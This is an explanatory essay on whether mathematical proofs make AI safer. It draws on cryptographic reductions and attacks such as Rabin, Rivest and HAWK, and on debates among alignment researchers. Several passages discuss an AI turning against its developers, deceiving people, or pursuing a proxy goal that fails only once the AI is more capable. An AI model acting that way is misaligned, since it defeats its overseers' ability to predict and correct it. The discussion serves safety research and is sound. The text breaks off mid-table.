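# Mathematical proofs in AI safety without whole-system guarantees

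## What a proof about a system says

A mathematical proof about a computer system shows that the system, as described on paper, has a stated property. People have proved properties of encryption schemes, spacecraft software, operating systems and, more recently, neural networks, the trained systems of simple arithmetic units behind modern AI. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about how useful these proofs are for their work. Nobody has proved that a whole AI system will behave well in the world. Most of what people can prove concerns one algorithm, one component or one simplified setting, and whether such limited results make AI safer depends first on what they establish. Cryptography is a good field in which to examine this, because designers publish proofs and attackers then look for ways around them.

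### Rabin's scheme

Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, described a public-key method for encrypting and signing messages. The key's owner picks two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n as the public key. To encrypt a message, written as a number x, the sender squares x, divides by n and sends the remainder, x² mod n. (Rabin's own function was x(x + b) mod n for some published b. Squaring is the case b = 0.) Recovering x means finding a square root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows p and q and seems very hard for everyone else.

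Suppose a device breaks the scheme by taking an encrypted number and returning a square root, without access to p or q. Rabin showed how to turn any such device into a machine for factoring n. For example, suppose n = 77, which is 7 × 11, but we don't know the factors. We choose a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. We then give 23 to the device, which may return any of the four numbers below 77 whose squares leave that remainder.

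| Root returned | Remainder mod 7 | Remainder mod 11 | Root minus 10 | Greatest common divisor with 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 77 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 7 |
| 67 | 4 | 1 | 57 | 1 |

If the device returns 45, the experimenter subtracts 10 to get 35 and computes the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which a computer can do quickly even for enormous numbers. The result is 7, a factor of 77. The root 32 gives the other factor, 11. The roots 67 and 10 give only 1 and 77, so the experimenter learns nothing from them and starts again with a new number. The remainders in the table explain why only some roots work. Both 45 and 10 leave 3 when divided by 7, but they leave different remainders when divided by 11, so their difference is a multiple of 7 and not of 11.

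No device can be rigged to return only the useless roots, because it receives only the number 23, which does not determine which of the four roots the experimenter started from. Each try therefore succeeds with probability one half, and ten tries in a row all fail about once in a thousand.

Rabin showed that, for any n, if the device finds square roots modulo n in F steps, then n can be factored in about 2F steps. If the device works for only one number in a thousand, factoring takes about 2,000F steps. So if factoring a certain n takes at least 10²⁰ steps, finding square roots for even one number in a thousand takes at least about 5 × 10¹⁶. Rabin considered such rare successes because an attacker with a computer can search for messages worth forging, such as payment instructions, and a scheme that failed in one case out of a hundred would be too risky for commerce. Nobody had a theorem like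 this for RSA, the better-known scheme that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published the year before. Breaking RSA is at most as hard as factoring, and it might be easier.

Cryptographers call this type of argument a reduction. It turns any method of breaking the scheme into a method of solving another problem, here factoring, so if factoring is infeasible, breaking the scheme is too.

### If these assumptions hold

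Like every other proof about a system, the result has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property follows". The property is a *formal specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. In Rabin's case, the property is roughly that nobody without p and q can recover square roots in practice, even for a small fraction of numbers.

The proof is about a *system model*, which is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, not a trained AI model. Rabin's system model contains n, the squaring function, and an adversary who has n, an encrypted number and a computer, but it leaves out physical details such as the office, the clerk and the power cable. To apply the theorem to an actual bank, one has to add a *bridging assumption*, an unproved claim that the real world matches the system model closely enough for the proof to apply. The bank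 also needs a *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice. For Rabin's scheme, that includes the program that picks the primes p and q, the processor that multiplies them, and whatever the owner uses to store them.

Rabin wrote his proof for human readers. In *formal verification*, people prove that a system model meets a formal specification, usually with a computer checking each step. Programs that do this checking, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are called *proof assistants*. *Model checking* instead automatically searches every reachable state of a system model for a violation of the specification.

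With either method, the computer checks whatever description it is given. If a model checker is given a toy version of Rabin's scheme in which the adversary only listens and has no way to factor, it will find no violation. If the description also lets the adversary ask the owner to decrypt a number, the model checker will find a violation within a few steps.

### The same calculation as an attack

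Real adversaries can sometimes do that. One of them picks 10, computes 23 from it and asks the owner to decrypt 23. The owner, who knows the factors, replies with 45. The adversary subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35, computes the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which is 7, and can then read every message sent to that key. If the owner replies with 67 instead, the adversary tries again with another number.

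This attack follows Rabin's proof line for line, with the owner in place of the imaginary device. Ron Rivest, the R in RSA, pointed out the problem not long after 1979. Luke Muehlhauser recounts this in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The attack works so well because the theorem is correct. Any source of square roots can be used to find the factors, and the owner provides square roots.

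Rabin had considered a version of this danger for signatures. The owner signs a message by publishing a square root, so an adversary might submit messages for signing and try to learn the factors from the replies. Rabin doubted that this was a serious threat, because the owner first applies a hashing function, which turns the message into a number the adversary cannot easily control. As a precaution, he still had the owner add a random string to the message before hashing it. A string of 60 binary digits has about 10¹⁸ possible values, so the adversary can no longer arrange for the owner to take the root of a chosen number such as 23. This change to the system makes the bridging assumption believable without changing the theorem.

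### Three ways such a proof misleads

Muehlhauser's complaint was about the phrase "provably secure", which sellers attach to schemes with proofs like Rabin's. He gave three reasons why it misleads.

Rabin's security proof assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. Rabin relied on the fact that people could not do it in practice, and any security proof built on factoring relies on the same fact. If someone found a fast factoring method, his scheme would be insecure even though his theorem would still be true.

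A specification can also omit an attack. Rivest's observation is one example, and MIRI gives another from 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by using the error messages returned after failed attempts. A specification that assumes the adversary sees only encrypted text misses this attack, because an adversary on a network can also receive error messages. Side channels are a broader class of such attacks. A computer draws power and gives off radiation as it runs, and an attacker who measures either can sometimes work out the secret key statistically. Security proofs usually leave out these physical effects because their system models contain only numbers and algorithms.

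A proof can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof contained a mistake that nobody had noticed.

Nobody has properly measured how often this happens. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes which suggest that theorems are often true even when their proofs are wrong. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly remarked that most new results were true while perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems. These anecdotes are less reassuring for security than for mathematics in general. A gap in a theorem about infinite series can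 be harmless for decades, but an attacker has a reason to look for gaps in a security proof, and in the Boldyreva case the result was wrong as well as the proof. Proof assistants are good at preventing such gaps, though they occasionally have bugs, but they don't help with unproved assumptions or attacks that nobody considered.

Reductions are still useful, as Muehlhauser said, citing the cryptographer Ivan Damgård. Because of Rabin's theorem, the only mathematical problem a user of his scheme has to worry about is factoring, which many people have studied, as long as the owner hands out no roots. Without the theorem, the user would also have to worry about any method of taking square roots that might avoid factoring. A reduction also helps designers know where to look after a break. Muehlhauser concluded that proofs offer more precision than any other method and work best alongside others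 such as testing, and he held the same view about AI.

### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme with a published security proof. Ten cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers and submitted it in June 2023 to a selection process run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. By May 2026 it was one of the last nine candidates out of 40. On July 28 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. No product was using it, but the case needs careful description because it is easy to misstate which part of HAWK failed.

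HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private key is a set of short vectors that generates such a grid. The public key records the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. Anyone who recovers the vectors, or an equivalent set, can sign in the owner's name.

The main theorem in *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the designers' specification of the scheme, reduces forgery to a puzzle called the one-more shortest vector problem, or omSVP. The solver may ask for many short vectors from the grid and must then produce another short one that is not a trivial variation on those received. If the hash function is modelled as perfectly random, anyone who can forge a HAWK signature can also solve omSVP with at most about a thousand times the effort. The theorem also requires longer random strings than the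 scheme uses.

In 2024, before any AI system was involved, Luo and colleagues found a problem with this result. A public formula turns any short vector in the grid into a different one of the same length, so a solver could win the original puzzle by asking for one vector and applying the formula. The designers added the formula to their list of trivial variations and proved the theorem again, with hardly any change in the overhead.

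Bos and colleagues also acknowledged a worse problem. Even the amended puzzle is easy at the key sizes they chose. The solver can submit the vector with coordinates (1, 0) without asking for any others, because it corresponds to one of the private key's own vectors and is short enough to count as a solution. At those sizes, the theorem therefore shows only that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve a puzzle that everybody can solve. The designers called the reduction "vacuous" for that reason. Larger keys would have fixed this, but small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. The designers knew no way to turn such a vector into a forgery, so they kept the reduction as evidence that the design was sound and set the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

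A second theorem mattered more. A grid has symmetries, ways of moving it that bring every point onto another point, and a few of HAWK's are easy to compute from the public key. In 2025 van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who could compute any other symmetry would need to search a grid of only half the dimension, which would halve the number of bits of security. This estimate relies on standard rules of thumb about lattice algorithms. Like Rabin's reduction, theirs also describes an attack with one step missing, in this case a way to compute another symmetry. They took the result as evidence that other symmetries are hard to find, but added that it might just as well mean that the private key is easier to find than people assumed.

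Claude Mythos Preview found the missing part. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices. HAWK builds its grid from numbers that are combinations of powers of a single complex number, ζ. Earlier attacks relied on the arithmetic still working when ζ is replaced with 1/ζ, whereas the new attack replaces ζ with −ζ.

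Straznickas and Weis give the steps in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Using only the public key, the attacker computes a second grid, of half the original dimension, whose shortest vectors include one that encodes the hidden symmetry. A search finds that vector, and the method of van Gent and Pulles converts the symmetry into a working private key. Each search takes place in about a quarter of the original grid's dimension, which greatly reduces the work because the number of operations grows exponentially with dimension. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes proposed for real use, the estimated number of elementary operations needed to find the key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of more than four trillion. For HAWK-1024 it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸².

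Both remain far out of practical reach. The attackers did break HAWK-256 outright, a deliberately small version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) put the expected running time at three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack program finishes by signing a message with the recovered key and running the official HAWK software to confirm that the signature is valid, so anyone can check the break without relying on the mathematics.

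The attack disproved an estimate that no theorem supported, that nobody could recover the private key much faster than known methods allowed. The designers had relied on that estimate to choose the key sizes, which were therefore too small for the security they had claimed. A weaker form of the underlying assumption survives, because finding the key still takes exponential time, as far as anyone knows. Nobody found an error in the forgery proof, and the attack does not contradict it. Nor did the attack refute the assumption in that proof, since the designers had already explained that omSVP was easy at their key sizes. The HAWK team could in principle have doubled the parameters, but they withdrew because that would have made HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

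NIST had identified HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge, a judgement John Preuß Mattsson quoted in May 2026 in the discussion thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). HAWK's specification also had a gap. Bos and colleagues reported that other researchers had attacked the reference software by measuring a device's power consumption, and that the available countermeasures seemed to work but had not been proved to.

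### Adding up the chances

If the assumptions are true, the specification covers everything that matters and the proof is correct, the system does not fail in the way the specification was meant to exclude. A failure therefore needs at least one fault among the three, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(the specification is incomplete) + P(the proof is wrong)

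The assumptions here include the bridging assumptions and the soundness of the trusted base. The faults need not be independent. A forgotten attack might count as both a false bridging assumption and an incomplete specification, but counting it twice only loosens the bound.

As an illustration, the chance of an error might be 0.05 for the assumptions, 0.10 for the specification and 0.0001 for a computer-checked proof, which add up to 0.1501. A perfect proof checker would lower the total only to 0.15, while halving the chance of an incomplete specification would lower it to 0.1001. If only people have checked the proof and its chance of error is 0.05, the total is 0.20, and moving to a proof assistant removes about a quarter of it. Adopting machine checking can therefore be a real gain, but refining the checker after that adds almost nothing.

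The bound is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower, because a false assumption does not always lead to harm. The bound can also be uninformative. For HAWK at its real key sizes, the chance that omSVP was easy was 1, so the forgery theorem put no limit on the chance of failure, however carefully anyone had checked the theorem.

People deciding whether to use a system therefore need more than a proof. In many industries, they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, combining proofs, tests and judgement. With the values above, the proof accounts for the 0.0001, and tests and judgement have to cover the rest.

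Rabin's theorem is a *local result*, a proof about one component, algorithm or idealised setting under stated assumptions. An *end-to-end guarantee* would be a proof that a whole system, acting in the real world, will not cause a specified harm, for example that a bank using Rabin's signatures will never pay out on a forged instruction. That proof would need a system model that covers not only the squaring function but also the software around it, the machines that run the software, the storage of p and q, and the bank's employees. People know how to prove theorems about software and hardware, but nobody has a system model good enough to prove anything about a clerk who might copy the two primes and sell them.

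## The argument for proofs as one tool among several

Critics often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, of wanting "provably friendly" AI, meaning AI with a mathematical proof that it will treat people well. In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser rejected that description. He argued that proofs about AI can mislead in the same ways as proofs about encryption, and that the specification would be much harder to write. A cryptographer can define a forged signature in a line or two, but defining what it means for a powerful AI to be friendly takes a lot of philosophy, and he thought people have a poor record in philosophy. He therefore argued only that, other things being equal, a system with a proof deserves more confidence than the same system without one.

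The proofs he had in mind were also narrower than the critics' phrase suggests. Some would concern an AI's internal structure. For example, an AI that rewrites its own code might prove before each change that the new version will pursue the same goals. That proof would cover the program but not the effects of pursuing those goals in the physical world.

Muehlhauser also suggested that early general-purpose AIs might consist of layers, with only the top control layer designed to allow proofs. In a delivery drone built this way, trained neural networks might recognise obstacles and estimate the battery charge, while a small program above them decides whether to keep flying. Engineers could prove that the program always orders a landing when the estimate drops below 20%. The drone could still crash, without contradicting the theorem, if the network estimates 60% when the battery is nearly empty.

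On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think nobody could prove, probably even in principle, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) will be good, because the proof would depend on a description of the world that might be wrong. For example, a proof that assumes ideal transistors could show that a computer's memory is protected, but the Rowhammer attack could still change that memory. They also think such a proof probably wouldn't be worth the effort, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They oppose building superintelligence because they expect it to end in disaster by default, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts.

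### Helpful or indispensable

Muehlhauser's essay also contains a much stronger statement, which he gave as MIRI's message about friendly AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later asked online whether anyone believed something like this. He distinguished two views. The first is that, with so much at stake, it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial. The second is a prediction that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. Shah was unsure about the first view and rejected the second.

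Shah still sketched a case for the prediction, on the grounds that powerful AI will change the world enormously, for better or worse, and that human values are easy to get slightly wrong. Bad outcomes would then be far more likely than good ones, and only a proof could rule out all the bad ones. He would probably have accepted this argument if the only way to build an AI were to write down a goal and hand it to a perfect optimiser, but he thought people had many other options.

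This argument calls for an end-to-end guarantee, since it demands a proof that running the system will be beneficial. Another participant argued that somebody would first have to express "running this AI will be beneficial" in mathematics, and that the only way to check the definition would be for many competent people to look for flaws in it and fail. They could instead look for flaws in the AI's design directly and prove narrower properties, such as that its goals survive self-modification. The definition would be shorter than the whole design, so there would be less to inspect. But proving that the AI satisfies the definition might take a great deal of effort, and designers might have to build a less capable system to make the proof possible. The participant thought it was too early to choose between these approaches.

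A narrower theorem usually has the form "if X is true, the system is safe in this respect". Anyone who accepts the theorem should be at least as confident of the conclusion as of X:

P(safe in this respect) ≥ P(X)

If engineers who have studied the theorem are 90% sure of X, they should be at least 90% sure of the safety property. That is a large gain if tests had left them only 60% sure, but little or none if tests had already made them 95% sure. They don't need a proof of X. In a different discussion, a commenter was willing to switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, without a proof of the conjecture.

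### Ten thousand steps

Muehlhauser quotes a 2005 mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky argued that, if the axioms of a formal system don't contradict each other, a proof of ten thousand steps in that system is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure."

An informal argument, by contrast, becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each step is 99.99% reliable and errors occur independently, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.9999ⁿ.

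| Number of steps | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

To be 99% sure of all 10,000 steps, people would have to get their error rate down to about one in a million per step. With a proof assistant, the same program checks every step, so the main risks are a bug in that program and a contradiction in the axioms. Neither risk grows much with the proof's length. Yudkowsky overstated this slightly, because a longer proof may use more of the checker's features and gives a faulty memory chip more time to corrupt something. Checking the proof again on another machine, preferably with a different checker, removes most of that risk.

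People have used computers to check proofs of this length for two decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts Georges Gonthier's 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, at about 60,000 lines. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. A human reader would almost certainly miss something in a text that long. Even specialists can overlook a problem in an ordinary paper for years. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematical Experiments* (Asvin G., 2025) describes a result that Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1989, nine years before Carlos Simpson published an argument contradicting it.

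The 36.8% in the table is the chance that every step is right, but the conclusion may be true even if a step is wrong. In Hilbert's papers, the conclusions usually held even where a step was wrong. Mathematicians also test a conclusion against examples and other results, so a long argument is rarely as fragile as multiplying the probabilities suggests. This helps less with software, where a proof may consist of thousands of dull cases that nobody has any intuition about.

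Yudkowsky's main concern was self-modification. If an AI rewrites itself ten thousand times, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of damaging its goals each time, it has only a 37% chance of keeping them throughout. He compared proving each rewrite correct to verifying a processor design. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove such a design correct on its own in the age of the universe, but that engineers can choose the intermediate results and let a machine check the proof. He hoped that an AI able to reason at least as well as a human mathematician could do the same for its own code.

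The argument applies to any local result that a computer can check, so it doesn't require a proof about a whole system. But checking reduces only the chance that the proof is wrong, so an AI that starts with a badly specified goal will still have that goal after ten thousand correctly proved rewrites.

### Extrapolating from tests

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made another argument in an exchange with Shah. When mistakes do little harm, people can learn by trial and error. They can't learn that way with a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI, where mistakes are too serious, so they test parts of the system in conditions as close to the real ones as possible. Kosoy wrote that "without theory you cannot extrapolate" from such tests, because people would not know which results carry over.

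Shah answered that he extrapolated all the time without theorems. He usually wrote programs for new problems without proving them correct, and they mostly worked. For complicated real environments, he thought people could either prove nothing or prove something from unrealistic assumptions. In his example, an engineer proves that a bridge is safe as long as the forces on it stay below some limit, and sets the limit with wind and traffic in mind. But the engineer has never thought of resonance, in which small pushes in time with the bridge's natural swing make it swing further and further until it fails.

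Kosoy replied that the engineer doesn't need to have thought of resonance, because it follows from the equation of motion for anything that swings. In the simplest case the equation is

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F(t)

where x is how far the bridge has moved from its resting position, x′ and x″ are its velocity and acceleration, m is its mass, c measures the friction that damps the swing, k is its stiffness and F(t) is the push at time t.

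Suppose a steady push moves the bridge by 1 centimetre, and the damping is 1% of the amount that would stop it from swinging. If a push of the same maximum strength rises and falls smoothly in time with the bridge's natural swing, the movement grows to 50 centimetres. The worst case is a full push that switches direction in time with the swing, which moves the bridge about 64 centimetres. To prove that the bridge survives every pattern of pushes up to that strength, an engineer has to design for 64 centimetres, even if no one knows about resonance.

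Shah asked Kosoy to imagine being someone who had never seen resonance bring down a bridge. Kosoy's answer still works for that person, because a proof that covers the strength and timing of the forces also covers resonance, provided its assumptions are realistic. Kosoy conceded that bridge builders had not always been so careful.

But the equation itself assumes that the push doesn't depend on how the bridge is moving. That assumption failed for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940. As the deck twisted, it changed the force of the wind in a way that increased the twisting. This is like making c negative in the equation, so that the swing grows however weak the first push was. Kosoy's kind of theorem can therefore protect people from dangers they never listed, but only from those that the equation includes.

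Kosoy's partial remedy for this was to calculate how wrong an assumption can be before the result fails, then use outside knowledge to check that the real error is smaller. If the bridge's damping is half what the engineer assumed, the worst swing doubles to about 127 centimetres, so a bridge built for 130 would survive the mistake. Engineers can shake the bridge to measure its actual damping.

It is harder to see what they would measure for AI. Kosoy imagined a theorem that a certain neural network can learn any function in some large mathematical family. To conclude that the network can match human reasoning, one might assume that a day of human thinking is a function in that family. Shah expected to find at least one such bridging assumption implausible. Kosoy agreed that people would have to judge the assumptions using knowledge from outside mathematics, including physics, cognitive science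 and experiments on trained networks. Kosoy also agreed that they might have to settle for unrealistic models if time ran short, but saw no reason to give up on realistic ones so early.

Kosoy wrote *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* in reply to Shah, who had asked why AI safety needs theory when making a sandwich does not. People have always made food, they can judge the result by taste, and they can tolerate many failures. They have none of these advantages with AI. Mathematics partly makes up for this by letting them draw conclusions from less data and by making every step of their reasoning visible to others.

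A research mathematician who commented on the essay thought this was too flattering to mathematics, which in practice involves a great deal of intuition and unstated context. The commenter wanted advanced mathematics to be necessary for AI safety but was not sure it was. Another mathematician replied that people still agree far more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is. A third commenter said that mathematics has been much less effective in biology than in physics, which matters if trained networks turn out to be more like organisms than like the systems physicists study.

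The case for theory is strongest where a local result shows which test results will carry over to new conditions. Relying on theory alone would require an end-to-end guarantee, and Kosoy did not propose that. In Kosoy's view, confidence in safety comes from theory and tests together, and the share of theory should rise with the stakes and the novelty of the project.

### What a missing proof suggests

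Unlike Shah, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the discussion, expected things to go very badly without proofs, although he thought the proofs themselves would contribute little to safety. He regarded a missing proof as evidence that people did not understand the system well enough to predict whether it was safe. He expected that once they did, a team of experts could reliably produce the proof in a year or two.

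Wentworth's example was sorting. Twenty different names can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many to test one by one. But a list is in alphabetical order exactly when each of its 19 pairs of neighbours is in order. Suppose a program takes the names one at a time and inserts each in its proper place among those already sorted. The sorted part is in order after every insertion, so the whole list is in order at the end. The idea behind the program also supplies the proof, and he expected the same for alignment once researchers found the right ideas.

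Shah doubted that anyone would find a definition of deception precise enough for a perfect checker, as there is for sorting, though people can recognise clear cases. Someone who reads the conversations between Alice and Bob can often tell whether Bob is manipulating her, but can hardly prove that he will never manipulate anyone. Shah also wanted tests to examine more than an AI's answers. With good interpretability methods, ways of finding out what happens inside a trained network, researchers could give an AI a scenario and see whether it checks if it could deceive them. He acknowledged that such methods did not yet exist.

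He then asked why AI should need proofs when other engineers get most of their confidence from expensive tests, such as wind tunnels for rockets and crash tests for cars. Wentworth disagreed with this description. In every branch of engineering he had studied, engineers start with principles they understand, design something they expect to be safe, and test it as a double check. The tests catch simple mistakes, such as mixing up metric and other units, or reveal something the designers forgot, such as the effect of air on a bridge. Engineers also use safety factors, such as giving a beam twice the strength or a wire twice the capacity that their calculations require. Wentworth wrote that nobody can do this for an AI because "we do not even know what number we could double" to make it safer.

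Shah's earlier bridge example shows that doubling a requirement helps only if the engineer understands which quantity to double. An engineer who thinks only of steady pushes and doubles the requirement will build for 2 centimetres of movement, which won't protect against a swing of 50. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes a similar lack of understanding in AI, where engineers mostly train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to comprehend the minds that result.

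Safety factors, however, are better evidence that engineers understand a structure than that they have proved it safe. Engineers make a beam twice as strong partly because they can't establish the exact loads it will carry, and people cross many sound bridges that nobody has formally proved safe. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of poor understanding if nobody has tried to find one. It is much stronger evidence if capable people have tried for years and can't even state the theorem they want, which is closer to the situation with alignment.

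A proof does not guarantee understanding either. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on computer calculation, and a reader can accept the theorem without learning much about why it is true. So Wentworth's argument is a reason to prefer local results that come from understanding a component, as with sorting, to proofs that a machine finds by working through cases.

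### Opponents who look for exceptions

Shah thought the best argument against his own position was that only a proof can give you confidence if an adversary is optimising against you. He considered this somewhat true in computer security. If a system passes a million randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. That may be good enough for ordinary users, who rarely meet the exceptions. But there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. If one in a million of them causes a failure, an attacker needs to find only one of about 10⁸⁸ such sequences, all of which a theorem covering every input would rule out.

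A proof rules out attacks only within its model of the system, and clever opponents also look outside that model. Rivest's attack on Rabin's scheme used the key owner's replies, and Rowhammer uses electrical effects between memory cells. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that how accurate a model must be for safety depends on the strength of the adversary. A model of a computer that is good enough against a bored teenager may be useless against an intelligence agency, and a superintelligence might exploit physical effects that no human attacker has considered.

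This argument comes closer than the other arguments for proofs to requiring an end-to-end guarantee, because an opponent who can't break the proved component will attack another one. A local result is still valuable if it closes the easiest route of attack, or if the other routes are few enough for people to watch. It is much less useful against an opponent who can find routes the defenders don't know about.

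Shah's answer was to avoid having an adversary. Developers can't choose who attacks their system from outside, but they may be able to make sure that the AI itself isn't working against them. He thought they could become confident of this without a proof, just as people board flights successfully without proving that they will or learning how by trial and error. An AI that comes to work against its developers must first learn that doing so is worthwhile, and Shah thought the developers could notice when that happened.

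One participant replied that nobody knows why everyday confidence of this kind is justified, so it may fail with an intelligence far beyond our own. Another warned that a system might pursue a good substitute for its intended goal while it is weak and find ways around the intention only once it is more capable, so developers would notice nothing wrong in early tests. Shah agreed that he couldn't rely on his argument if he wanted more than 99% confidence. But he expected developers to deploy advanced AI with less confidence than they should have anyway, so he put more weight on methods that would make a good outcome more likely.

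### Cost and false confidence

By 2023 most AI safety researchers had turned from mathematics to experiments on language models, and Yudkowsky had concluded that too little time remained for mathematical work to have much effect. That year the researcher David Manheim called this conclusion premature at best. He argued that researchers who experiment on trained networks were often studying problems that theorists had identified years earlier, and that theoretical arguments had also influenced policy. He also thought there might be more time than people feared, especially if governments slowed development. Even if practical methods and regulation worked for AI at roughly human level, he did not expect them to control systems far beyond it. But they might work for a decade or two, which would give theorists time to prepare for those systems.

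The obvious objection is that people who prove theorems could be doing something more urgent. Manheim replied that experimental safety work was no longer badly short of money and that good mathematicians are not necessarily good at training neural networks. He also thought theory was less likely than most safety research to help developers build more powerful AI. One commenter added that theory costs very little because it needs few programmers and computers. Another was less sure that theory was harmless and had kept several ideas private for more than a year, because a theorem about how a planning program behaves might also help someone build a better one.

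Manheim's reply about money and talent doesn't address competition between developers. In another discussion of safety theorems, a participant pointed to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Ethereum's developers moved quickly and accepted security failures that cost users hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that split from them started Cardano, which was designed with formal verification in mind, but it did not overtake Ethereum. The participant concluded that teams devoted to theory tend to lose a race, but admitted that Ethereum's head start might explain the result. An AI developer who waits for a proof may also fall behind a rival who doesn't.

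Proofs can also make people too confident. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a team with a flawless, computer-checked proof that its training process produces a safe AI. The proof treats training as smooth, but real training happens in separate steps. At one critical point, a step takes the network to the wrong side, and the resulting AI is deadly. In a variation, the contractors who run the training forget one set of exercises and add it later, when it no longer has any effect.

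The difference between smooth movement and steps shows up even in a problem with one number. Suppose the aim is to make x² as small as possible by always moving x downhill. It is easy to prove that if x moves smoothly, it approaches 0 from any starting point. A computer instead moves x in steps, each time subtracting the slope, 2x, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x shrinks towards 0 as it does in the smooth case. With a step size of 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2. Starting from 1, x goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps getting further from 0.

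The person defending safety theorems in that discussion replied that this was bad practice, not a flaw in theorems themselves, and that researchers should start with simple results and weak assumptions, test them on real systems, and build only on those that hold up. For the one-number problem, that would mean proving a theorem about the steps themselves, which is also easy: x approaches 0 from every starting point exactly when the step size is between 0 and 1.

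## Spaceflight

People who want more mathematics in AI safety often compare AI with spaceflight. Kosoy used a Mars mission to argue that tests need theory. Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) is about reaching the Moon in a world where engineers have aeroplanes and hope to build rockets, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, a stand-in for MIRI. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can point the nose at the Moon, take off and correct the course on the way. Beth expects such a rocket to miss, and thinks nobody yet knows what path would reach the Moon.

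Beth's institute therefore studies an easier problem: how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle the Earth forever, if the Earth were a perfect sphere without air. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth agrees, but says anyone able to plan a Moon landing could easily solve the cannonball problem, so it is alarming that nobody can. Yudkowsky saw MIRI's work on idealised AI in the same way. He did not expect real systems to look like the ones in the theorems, but he thought people who could not solve the simple case would not manage the real one.

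Beth says that someone who can prove a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum might add steering jets and have some chance of getting there in reality. Without that understanding, she puts the chance at about zero. She doesn't promise success even for a design that seems completely solid, which she would give about an 85% chance in good conditions. She asks Alfonso to describe the path a simplified rocket would follow, precisely enough for someone else to find a mistake in it. This is a milder demand than the slogan about proving an AI correct, but Beth is just as pessimistic about designs that don't meet it.

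### From the cannonball to the launch pad

In the cannonball problem, a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 km/s keeps falling without getting any closer to the ground. It drops about 4.9 metres in the first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over the 7.9 kilometres it travels in that time. In general, the required speed is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the planet's radius.

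No cannon can do this on the real Earth, but engineers use almost the same number. *Find the Delta-V Requirement for L.E.O* (Anacker, 2000) adds up the speed a rocket needs to reach an orbit 200 kilometres high.

| Item | Metres per second |
|---|---|
| Orbital speed at 200 km | 7,789 |
| Loss to gravity during the climb | about 1,400 |
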